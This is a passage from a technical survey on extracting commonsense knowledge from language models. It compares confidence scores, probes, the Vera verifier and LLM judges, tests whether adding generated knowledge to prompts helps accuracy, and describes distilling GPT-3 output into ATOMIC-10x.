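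These figures are less impressive than they look because Llama 3 answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. Always predicting failure would have been right 72.5% of the time. On MMLU, the test of academic subjects, the early prediction beat a constant guess more clearly, by 72% to 62%.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models hold knowledge that their outputs don't reveal. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

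K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K resembles AUROC, but it is computed over the possible answers to a single question. Its value depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, including P(True), while internal scores can use hidden states.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2's token probabilities put "BMW" first and ranked three pairs correctly. P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

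The full test covered three models and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, which was always P(True). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when Gekhman and colleagues added it to the list.

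This is good evidence that hidden states contain information that the usual scores miss, but the comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while P(True) had no training. A probe can also pick up shortcuts from the wording of a question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would vary. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a probe on the earliest informative layer did no better than a classifier that saw only which words the question contained. Probes trained on commonsense statements need the same check.

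Ye and colleagues found a similar gap for rare facts. OLMo 2's smallest model answered 87% of multiple-choice questions about common subjects correctly, but only 54% about subjects that appeared once in its training text. The probe scored 82% on the common subjects and 84% on the rare ones, so the hidden states contained usable information about rare facts even where the model chose the wrong answer.

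A probe can only filter statements that the model writes. When Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose just from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

Probes also lose accuracy on self-consistent errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, they scored 0.75 to 0.86 on those errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the others. Accuracy also fell when the training questions came from a different subject area. Tan and colleagues then had a second model read the answer and trained another probe on its hidden states. Combining the two probes' scores raised the result on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This works because different models often have different misconceptions. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-weight Qwen model made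 self-consistent errors.

### Vera, a checker trained on commonsense statements

A verifier is a separate model trained to judge whether a statement is plausible. The best known for common sense is Vera, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained on about 7 million true and false statements. They took most of the statements from two knowledge bases and made false ones by replacing the subject of a true statement with a random one. The rest came from 19 question sets. A multiple-choice question about where to keep milk might give one true statement, "People keep milk in a fridge", and several false ones, such as "People keep milk in a drawer".

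Vera converts the hidden state of a statement x into a number z and then into a score s between 0 and 1. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties. The first treats each statement separately and is −log s for a true statement and −log(1 − s) for a false one. The second compares statements made from the same question:

penalty = −log [exp(z_true) / Σ_c exp(z_c)]

This makes the model sensitive to small differences, such as "fridge" versus "drawer". The third loss pulls the hidden states of true statements towards each other and away from those of false ones. Without it, Vera did worse mainly on question sets it had not seen in training.

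The table shows average accuracy at choosing the right statement or labelling a single one.

| Checker | Question sets used in training | New sets, similar tasks | New sets, less similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 85.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Flan-T5, a general model | 79.5% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 72.4% | 77.4% | 70.3% |

GPT-4's figures may be too low because its token probabilities were unavailable. Vera did far better on new sets than the critic built to filter ATOMIC-10x, which stayed below 44% on all three groups. Vera's calibration error was at most 0.03 on the question sets and 0.08 on statements that other models had generated. Filtering with Vera also helped another model answer questions. That model's average accuracy was 67.4% with unfiltered GPT-3 statements added to the questions and 70.7% with only those that Vera scored above 0.5.

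Vera scores any input, even on subjects outside its training. Liu and colleagues warn against using it for encyclopaedic facts or fictional worlds, and they did not test it on moral questions. They also excluded statements without an objective true-or-false label, so Vera is poorly suited to generics such as "birds can fly" and customs such as tipping.

Vera also handles negation poorly. It scored the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse the next day at 0.86, and the claim that this is impossible at 0.48, though the two scores should add up to about 1. An easy safeguard is to score each statement together with its negation and set aside pairs whose scores don't sum to about 1.

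### A general model as judge

A strong general model can also label statements, as one did for GPTKB. It needs no special training and can handle topics that Vera wasn't built for. But if it learned the same misconception as the source model from similar text, it will label the false statement as true, and the measured accuracy of the collection will be too high. This risk is greatest when a model labels its own output, and using a different model removes only part of it.

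*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), such agreement reaches 60% on some benchmarks. Two models choosing wrong options at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

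The 60% and Tan and colleagues' 9.6% are compatible because the 60% is based only on questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is based on all of one model's self-consistent errors, including questions that the larger model may have answered correctly. A second model can catch an error when it has the right answer, but otherwise it may well make the same mistake.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts n judges with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

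n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge beat the panel's majority vote because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it. Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models also made nearly all of a specialised decision model's confident errors. Some of those apparent errors may reflect unclear grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

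Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find errors the judges share before combining their votes. For extracted common sense, people should supply these labels, including some for statements that all the judges approved.

### Comparisons on everyday knowledge

*Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores on CommonsenseQA. The table gives each score's AUROC, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

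| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.601 |
| Stated confidence | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.583 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.654 |
| Trained estimator | 0.728 | 0.708 | 0.705 |

The trained estimator is Han and colleagues' own method. They sampled many answers to each training question and trained the model to predict what share of its answers would be correct. The estimator ranked first with all three models, but for Qwen it barely beat stated confidence, which was slightly better calibrated. The ranking of the untrained scores varied by model. None of these scores separates correct statements from incorrect ones well enough to filter them without further checks.

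*Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* compared methods by how closely their rankings matched human judgements about everyday objects and situations. Its own method, which needs no labels, compares the model's hidden states for "There is a penguin" and "There is a black penguin" and treats a small difference as a sign that black is a plausible colour for a penguin. The numbers below are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

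| Score | Colour | Shape | Material | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2, text probability | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2, direct questions | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2, shift in meaning | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Image-and-text model, shift in meaning | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Vera did well on colour but worse than plain text probability on shape, so good results on question sets don't guarantee good results on every type of everyday fact. The image-and-text model did best on colour even though it was much smaller than Qwen2. Pictures show the usual colour of an object even when people don't mention it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated how many sheep are black, probably because "black sheep" is a common idiom.

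For the everyday questions, the direct method sampled 100 answers and ranked them by frequency. It did much worse than text probability, which suggests that sample agreement is unreliable when a question has several good answers. The set contained only 55 questions, so the small differences between the other methods mean little. The shift in meaning can rank options but doesn't give a threshold for accepting a statement, so it would need human labels to work as a filter.

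The most closely matched comparison used facts and mathematics. Ghosh and colleagues scored the same 842 questions in three ways and measured resolution, which is how far groups of answers with similar scores differ from average accuracy:

resolution = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × (acc(B_m) − average accuracy)²

Resolution was 0.064 for agreement between ten samples, 0.052 for a probe and 0.032 for stated confidence. But stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, because its adjusted values stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%. A probe could probably do better, since this one had learned to predict disagreement between samples instead of correctness. Mahaut and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on factual questions and found trained probes the most reliable.

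### Choosing a score

| | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | P(True), with each statement in a new message | A probe trained on about 2,000 labelled statements, ideally with a second model's hidden states |
| Closed model | Vera, or P(True) from an open model | Ten sampled answers per statement and a judge from another developer |

Scoring 100,000 statements with P(True) takes 100,000 short calls. Sampling ten answers per statement takes a million calls, plus a million comparisons to check which answers support the statement. A probe takes little compute to run, and its main expense is the labels. At BertNet's rate of 15 cents for three opinions, labelling 2,000 statements would cost $300, so even a modest project could afford a probe for an open model.

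For closed models, the choice is less certain. A current general model may well judge better than Vera, which dates from 2023, but Vera is free to run and its scores are already calibrated. Stated percentages are best used as a last resort or as one of several inputs.

With any of these scores, people should check some of the highest-scoring statements as well as those near the threshold. Checking borderline statements helps to set the threshold, but misconceptions that a model repeats every time will be among the highest-scoring statements.

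## Adding extracted knowledge to the prompt when the model answers

The simplest form of reintegration needs no training. A program adds one or more knowledge statements to the prompt alongside the question, and the model then answers. The statements can come from a stored knowledge base, but in most experiments a model writes new ones for each question. This can help even when the same model writes the statements and answers the question. Models often fail to use facts they can state, as in the car wash example, and putting a fact in the prompt makes it more likely to affect the answer. Early experiments found large gains, but with stronger models the same procedure often lowers accuracy.

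### Self-talk

*Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of this method. One example, from WinoGrande, is a question about whether Brett or Ian found a job less quickly after graduation. The program supplies the start of a question, "What is the purpose of", and a GPT-2 model completes it with "the internship?" The program then supplies the start of an answer, "The purpose of the internship is", and the model adds "to help people find jobs". The model writes five questions for each prepared opening and ten answers to each question.

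The program then combines every answer option with every clarification and calculates the length-normalised likelihood of each resulting text. It chooses the option in the highest-scoring combination, so a single clarification determines the answer.

With self-talk, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 66.0% on a test of causes and effects, from 50.6% to 58.0% on questions about time, from 63.4% to 69.5% on PIQA and from 41.1% to 43.9% on questions about social situations. It hardly changed on WinoGrande and fell from 34.0% to 26.9% on CommonsenseQA. These figures compare the best setup with self-talk to the best without it, and the two sometimes used different answering models. Averaged over all the answering models, the gain was about 4 percentage points on PIQA and 2 on the social questions.

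Shwartz and colleagues also asked people to judge the clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The judges considered many of them unhelpful or even false, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with their content.

### Generated knowledge prompting

The prepared openings limit what a model can say, and someone has to write new ones for each type of question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced them with five worked examples per question set. Each example pairs a question with a statement that helps answer it without giving the answer. For "penguins have ___ wings", they wrote "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird" rather than "Penguins have two wings".

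GPT-3 reads the examples and a new question, then writes 20 statements. A second model answers the question once on its own and once with each statement in front of it. If q is the question, k_1 to k_M are the statements and k_0 is an empty text, the chosen answer is

answer = argmax_a max_m P(a | k_m, q), for m = 0 to M

Here P is the probability the answering model gives to option a, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to one. The program keeps the answer with the highest P in any of the 21 attempts.

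One question was "clams have evolved to have ___ shells", with "no" and the numbers from zero to ten as options. The table shows three attempts to answer it. The 0.37, 0.18 and 0.89 are real results, but the other numbers and the statement about sand are illustrative.

| Text in front of the question | "no" | "one" | "two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Clams live in sand. | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
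| Clams have a bivalve shell. | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

Without the added knowledge, the model would answer "no". The highest probability in the table is 0.89, so the final answer is "two". The statement doesn't contain the number, so the answering model still had to connect "bivalve" with "two".

The rule favours statements that make the model confident, whether or not they are true. If GPT-3 had also written "A clam has one shell" and this had raised "one" to 0.93, the program would have answered "one". A confidence score could filter out false statements first, as Vera did with GPT-3's statements.

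The next table shows the answering models' accuracy on the development sets. T5 was not trained on these types of question, but UnifiedQA and Unicorn, which are based on T5, were.

| Question set | Answering model | Question alone | With knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (everyday numbers) | T5 | 67.5% | 78.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | T5 | 39.9% | 47.3% |
| QASC | T5 | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | UnifiedQA | 85.2% | 85.3% |
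| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Unicorn | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| QASC | UnifiedQA | 81.8% | 84.0% |

The untrained model gained 7 to 11 points, while the trained ones gained at most 2.5. Smaller answering models also gained more than larger ones. Statements written by larger models helped more. On NumerSense, statements from the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, raised T5's accuracy by 10.5 points, and those from a version with 6.7 billion raised it by 5.0. Statements from versions with 1.3 billion or fewer made no significant difference. GPT-3 also gained 9.0 points from its own statements, so they didn't have to come from a better model to help.

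Accuracy improved with more statements up to 20 and then declined, possibly because more of them were wrong. On QASC, keeping the single most confident answer gave 58.3% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for adding up each option's probabilities over all the attempts and 55.9% for multiplying them.

Two experts examined statements that had changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, up to 50 from each of two question sets. They rated 83% factually correct. Of the statements that had corrected an answer, they considered 93% helpful, a much better result than for self-talk. Of those that had made a right answer wrong and that they rated harmful, 86% were false.

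*UFO* (2023) simplified the method by using one set of worked examples for all types of question. A retrieval program then chose the best statement before the model answered, to reduce interference from the others.

### Why stronger models can lose accuracy

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested the method on five Llama chat models in *Why and How LLMs Benefit from Knowledge Introspection in Commonsense Reasoning*. They used the six question sets introduced at the start and two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Each model answered both directly and after writing its own knowledge.

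| Model | Direct answering, average | With knowledge, average | Change | Change on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54.45% | 57.93% | +3.48 | +1.34 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.94% | 67.44% | +3.50 | +2.45 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.24% | 73.03% | +1.79 | +1.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.60% | 75.53% | −0.07 | +3.87 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.09% | 83.72% | −2.37 | +8.44 |

Llama-3-70B lost more than seven points on both OpenBookQA and QASC, where more than 90% of its direct answers were right. It gained only on WinoGrande and, slightly, on CommonsenseQA 2.0, the two sets on which its direct answers were least accurate.

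To explain this pattern, Zhao and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rate each statement for correctness and relevance. They called a statement harmful if it fell short of the top rating on both, and useful otherwise. They then calculated two rates:

gain rate = P(direct answer wrong and answer with knowledge right | useful statement)

risk rate = P(direct answer right and answer with knowledge wrong | harmful statement)

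Stronger models generally had lower gain rates and higher risk rates, partly because they had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. Llama-3-70B answered only 14% of the questions wrongly, so even perfect statements could have corrected no more than that. The trend therefore doesn't prove that strong models make worse use of good statements.

The same arithmetic shows when knowledge is worth adding. Let A be the accuracy of direct answering, f the share of wrong answers that knowledge corrects and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Adding knowledge raises accuracy only if

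(1 − A) × f > A × b

A method raises Llama-2-7B's accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than about 1.2 times the share of right answers it spoils. For Llama-3-70B, the ratio has to be more than about 6.2. A method that corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones would raise Llama-2-7B's accuracy by about 8 points and lower Llama-3-70B's by more than 4.

Zhao and colleagues also used entropy to measure how the knowledge changed the model's uncertainty about the answer. It tended to reduce uncertainty in the weaker models and increase it in the stronger ones, especially when the statement was harmful. This arithmetic doesn't explain that difference. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the model to choose an answer "based on the given explanations". A strong model that would have answered correctly on its own was therefore told to rely on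 a poor statement. A prompt that allowed the model to ignore the statement might have done less damage.

### Where harmful statements come from, and a remedy

While writing a statement, a model draws on the words of the question through attention, which gives each earlier word a weight. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each word of the question had influenced each word of the statement. The total influence was higher for harmful statements than for useful ones, and it was concentrated in fewer words. For example, one question asks what kind of friends a man who fears illness never visits. Llama-2-7B wrote "The man had a fear of hospitals", which relates to the illness but doesn't mention the friends.

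The remedy has two stages and requires access to the model's internals. In the detection stage, a program estimates each statement's correctness from the model's confidence in each word it generated, and its relevance from the similarity between the statement's hidden states and the question's. The program discards statements that score below a threshold, which depends on the model's strength and the question set's difficulty.

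In the regeneration stage, the model writes a replacement while the program spreads its attention more widely. The program divides the attention scores by a temperature τ, in the same way that temperature scaling divides token scores:

τ = 1 + α × (1 − H / H_max)

H is the entropy of the attention weights and H_max is the highest entropy they could have. Zhao and colleagues set α to 1.7. If attention is already spread evenly, H equals H_max, τ is 1 and the weights stay the same. If all the attention falls on one word, τ is 2.7, which flattens the weights considerably. The replacement then has to pass the same filter.

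The table shows the average change from direct answering, in percentage points. For comparison, the last column shows step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking instead of background facts.

| Model | Always add knowledge | Filter only | Filter and rewrite | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +3.5 | +2.1 | +2.4 | −3.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | +3.5 | +3.4 | +4.0 | −2.9 |
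| Llama-2-70B | +1.8 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | −2.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The remedy prevents the losses, but it also discards statements that would have helped. Llama-2-7B did better when it used all the statements it generated. Llama-3-70B's gain on WinoGrande shrank from 8.4 points to 2.4, and its average score was no better than with step-by-step reasoning, which is much easier to set up.

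After the model rewrote the harmful statements, their average correctness rose from 0.31 to 1.38 and their average relevance from 0.63 to 1.24, both on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of this improvement would probably have happened on any second attempt, since these statements were selected for their low scores. Rewriting made useful statements slightly worse.

### Deciding when to use a statement

*Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) tests selective use in a different way. The task is to decide whether one sentence supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the first might describe a woman with a very big grin and the second might state that she has been shot. The first sentence doesn't rule out the second, but common sense makes it unlikely, because people who have been shot rarely grin.

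The study used 2,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, which is based on short image captions, and 2,000 from the harder ANLI. Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b each wrote one commonsense statement per pair and judged the pair with and without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 44% of Llama's statements and 64% of gpt-oss-120b's as correct on SNLI, and 38% and 57% on ANLI.

| Model and data | Direct answering | Always add the statement | Add it selectively |
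|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, SNLI | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SNLI | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ANLI | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ANLI | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Always adding the statement helped in two cases and hurt in two. It made both models more likely to treat the sentences as connected. On SNLI, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 69.0% on contradictions but fell from 95.8% to 73.9% on pairs with no clear connection. In one such pair, a woman helps a girl with an experiment, and the second sentence calls her the girl's mother. The generated statement, that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, is broadly true, but it led the model to conclude that the woman was the mother.

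The impressive selective figures come from a judge that was given the correct label and prompted to use it when rating each statement's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The program used the statement if its rating reached a threshold, usually 9, and otherwise kept the direct answer. When the label indicates that the woman may not be the mother, the judge can give the misleading statement a low rating, and the program keeps the direct answer. In practice nobody has the label in advance, as Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge, so their selective results are closer to an upper bound than to what a working system would achieve.

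The same scoring affects the 44% and 64%, so they aren't acceptance rates. A statement counted as correct only if the judge gave it at least 9 for helpfulness, so a true but unhelpful statement counted as wrong.

In *LINKED*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to select helpful statements without needing the correct answer at test time. For each training question, GPT-3.5 wrote several statements, then answered the question with and without each one. A statement was labelled good if the answer given with it was right, and bad otherwise. The small model learned from these labels to score a statement using only its text and the question. For a new question, GPT-3.5 writes five statements, and the small model ranks them. The best ones are joined and added to the prompt, GPT-3.5 answers three times, and the most common answer is used.

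| Question set | Direct answering | Step-by-step reasoning | Knowledge without ranking or voting | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70.6% | 69.2% | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| HellaSwag | 67.8% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 71.9% | 67.1% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| PIQA | 78.2% | 82.8% | 82.2% | 86.0% |

Of the 11 points gained on WinoGrande, 7.8 came from writing knowledge and the rest from the ranking and repeated answers. Each test set had only 500 questions, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The full method used about twice as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning.

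A change in accuracy shows only the net effect, so Li and colleagues also measured the share of wrong answers corrected and the share of right answers preserved. They combined the two shares using their harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. From this score and the accuracy on WinoGrande, it can be estimated that LINKED corrected about two-thirds of the wrong answers and made about 12% of the right ones wrong. The 11-point gain is therefore roughly 20 points from corrected answers minus 9 from new errors. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose about 4 points.

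### Statements from a model or from a knowledge base

A knowledge base can supply the statements instead, and which source works better depends on how well each fits the questions. On the main NumerSense test, sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of generics raised T5's accuracy by only 0.2 points, while GPT-3's statements raised it by 9.0. On QASC, when Liu and colleagues supplied the facts people had used to write the questions, accuracy reached 76.9%, against 58.3% with GPT-3's statements.

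In *MMCOMET*, Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026) linked phrases from the later version of the ATOMIC knowledge base to pictures, producing about 989,000 illustrated triples. For a given image and question, a program retrieves the closest phrases and adds them to the prompt. Kim and colleagues compared these retrieved phrases with phrases that a model wrote about the image, and the model-written phrases did worst on every task.

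This result doesn't settle the question for text. The model that wrote the phrases had only 8 billion weights, the comparison used 100 examples per task, and the tasks involved interpreting pictures. The curated graph also didn't always help. On questions about what people in a scene are doing and why, the version without pictures lowered one model's accuracy from 65.3% to 62.7%, while the illustrated version raised it to 66.4%. The drop apparently came from phrases that fit the words of the question but not the scene.

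Kim and colleagues also trained a router that can choose a type of knowledge to add, or none. On a broad test of image understanding, always adding knowledge lowered the accuracy of all four models by 1.6 to 3.4 points. With the router, the models scored 0 to 1 point higher than when answering directly. Most of the router's benefit came from leaving out knowledge that would have lowered accuracy, as with Zhao and colleagues' filter on their strongest model.

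### Knowledge or extra computation

A model that writes statements before it answers processes more text, and that alone might improve the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the statements with other text from GPT-3. They used random sentences generated without the question, continuations of the question, and GPT-3's answers to it. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from answering with only the question in the prompt.

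| Question set and model | Random sentences | Continuations | GPT-3's answers | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense, T5 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, T5 | −18.1 | +2.6 | +12.0 | +7.4 |
| QASC, T5 | +1.2 | +7.7 | +4.3 | +10.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, UnifiedQA | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, Unicorn | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.7 | +2.5 |
| QASC, UnifiedQA | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.2 | +2.3 |

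Adding random sentences to the prompt helped little and sometimes hurt performance badly, so extra length can't explain the larger gains. The added text being on topic explains more of them. On QASC, continuations of the question improved T5's performance three-quarters as much as extracted knowledge did. For UnifiedQA on CommonsenseQA, extracted knowledge was no better than random sentences.

The gains from self-talk seem to depend less on the knowledge added. On PIQA, Shwartz and colleagues tried 11 sources, including COMET, ConceptNet and fragments of up to five words from web text. Each raised accuracy by 3.6 to 4.4 points. Such different sources should have produced more varied results if their content had mattered much.

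Zhao and colleagues found contrary evidence when they compared adding knowledge with step-by-step reasoning. Both methods add text before the answer, but for the two weakest models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while added knowledge raised it by 3.5.

Modern reasoning models are different because developers train them to think before they answer. Using encyclopaedic questions, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated the effect of extra computation from the effect of the reasoning's content in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the model benefits from the extra computation. But the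 repeated phrase never raised accuracy as much as real reasoning did, and on the first set, accuracy fell once the repeated text exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

To test the effect of the reasoning's content, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's real reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list of facts recovered most of the improvement from reasoning, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was right. Reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

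Calderon and colleagues point out that a model might use these facts to infer an answer it has never stored. For example, it could recall that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and conclude that the band's first gig was there. Related facts can also make a stored answer easier to recall, as the researchers' tests of thinking suggested.

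If a reasoning model already recalls relevant facts before it answers, a separate knowledge step may add little, but the 2026 evidence on this is indirect. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added the words "think step-by-step" to factual questions, which raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b by just over one point on two question sets. The same words didn't help on mathematics, so reasoning models may still have room to improve at recall. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that step-by-step prompting raised reasoning scores in 14 of 16 models but knowledge scores in only nine, and the overall change in knowledge scores wasn't significant.

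Reasoning models can still benefit from knowledge that closely fits the problem. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), they improved much more with paragraphs written for the specific problem than with passages retrieved from a large collection, and instructions on how to proceed helped more than facts. The closest test for common sense is by Jayaweera and colleagues, who used the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. Always adding the model's statements to the prompt raised the score by 2.3 points on SNLI and lowered it by 1.8 on ANLI.

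### When to add knowledge and when to answer directly

A strong model should by default answer directly, without added knowledge, on questions it usually gets right. At 90% accuracy, added knowledge has to correct more than 9% of the wrong answers for every 1% of right answers it spoils, and none of the methods tested here comes close to that ratio on every question set. Adding knowledge makes more sense when direct accuracy is low, or when a small model gives the answers and a larger one can write the statements. WinoGrande is the clearest example among the six main question sets. Unfiltered knowledge raised the accuracy of both Llama-3-70B and GPT-3.5 on it by about 8 points.

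A trial on a few hundred labelled questions will show whether adding knowledge helps in a particular case. The researcher has the model answer each question with and without the knowledge, then counts how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If 20 out of 300 become right and 10 become wrong, accuracy rises by 3.3 percentage points, but a difference of that size could still be chance. The trial should also include step-by-step reasoning, which is simpler and sometimes works as well or better. A reasoning model should be tested with its normal thinking switched on.

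If adding knowledge does help, it is safer to add it selectively. The model could first answer directly, then write statements only when its confidence in that answer is low. If the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, the added statements would be less likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The trial will overstate the benefit if the method for selecting statements has access to the correct answer.

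The best number of statements depends on how the program uses them. Liu and colleagues got the best results with 20 because the model received them one at a time. Li and colleagues put the statements together in one prompt and found that one or two worked best. Either way, the prompt should tell the model that it may ignore a statement that seems false or irrelevant. If "not enough information" is a possible answer, the trial should count questions with that answer separately, because added knowledge hurt results most on those questions in Jayaweera and colleagues' tests.

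## Training a model on extracted knowledge

A statement in the prompt helps with one question. Researchers can also train a model on extracted statements, which changes its weights, so that it needs no added text when it answers. In the usual version, a large model (the teacher) writes the statements, a filter removes the bad ones, and a smaller model (the student) trains on the rest. This is a form of distillation, which normally means training a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output y:

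loss = −Σ_y P_teacher(y) × log P_student(y)

When the outputs are whole sentences, the sum has too many terms to compute. But it equals the average of −log P_student(y) over text the teacher generates, so the researcher can sample text from the teacher and train the student to predict it. This works even if the teacher's probabilities are hidden, and people can read and filter the text before training.

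### ATOMIC-10x

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used this method to extract if-then knowledge from GPT-3. They chose 100 well-written events from ATOMIC-2020, a later version of the human-written ATOMIC. Each prompt listed ten of these as numbered examples for GPT-3 to continue. The largest GPT-3 model wrote 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in ATOMIC-2020.

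GPT-3 then completed each event for seven relations. The table gives an example of each from the finished collection.

| Relation | Event | What GPT-3 added |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on X | X starts running | gets in shape |
| What X wants next | X and Y engage in an argument | to avoid Y |
| How X feels | X is not well liked | lonely |
| How others see X | X takes care of a monkey | kind |
| Why X does it | X takes up new employment | to be self-sufficient |
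| What X needed first | X learns to type fast | to have taken typing lessons |
| What could prevent it | X sings a song | X can't remember the lyrics |

Each relation had its own prompt with ten worked examples, worded so that the sentence implied the relation. For preconditions, the question was what needs to be true for the event to take place. One example was "X goes jogging", followed by "For this to happen, X needed to wear running shoes". The prompt ended with the new event, followed by "For this to happen," for GPT-3 to complete. Replacing "X" with ordinary names improved the results.

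West and colleagues requested ten completions for each pair of event and relation, nearly 12 million in all. The largest model would have cost too much, so they used Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. After they removed duplicates, 6.46 million triples remained. They called the collection ATOMIC-10x and estimated its cost at $6,000, or about 0.1 cents per triple. They estimated that ATOMIC-2020 cost $40,000, or about 6 cents per triple.

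### How strictly to filter

Human judges accepted 78.5% of the new triples and 86.8% of the human-written ones. To close the gap, West and colleagues collected one human judgement on each of 10,000 triples and used 8,000 of these judgements to train a critic, a classifier that predicts whether people would accept a triple. Vera makes similar predictions for a much wider range of statements.

The next table shows the results at four cutoffs. The last two columns are estimates based on the sizes and acceptance rates.

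| Collection | Triples | Acceptance rate | Acceptable triples | Acceptable share of those removed at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC-2020 | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million | – |
| ATOMIC-10x, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million | – |
| Lightest filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million | about 40% |
| Second cutoff | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million | about 70% |
| Third cutoff | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million | about 85% |
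| Strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million | about 90% |

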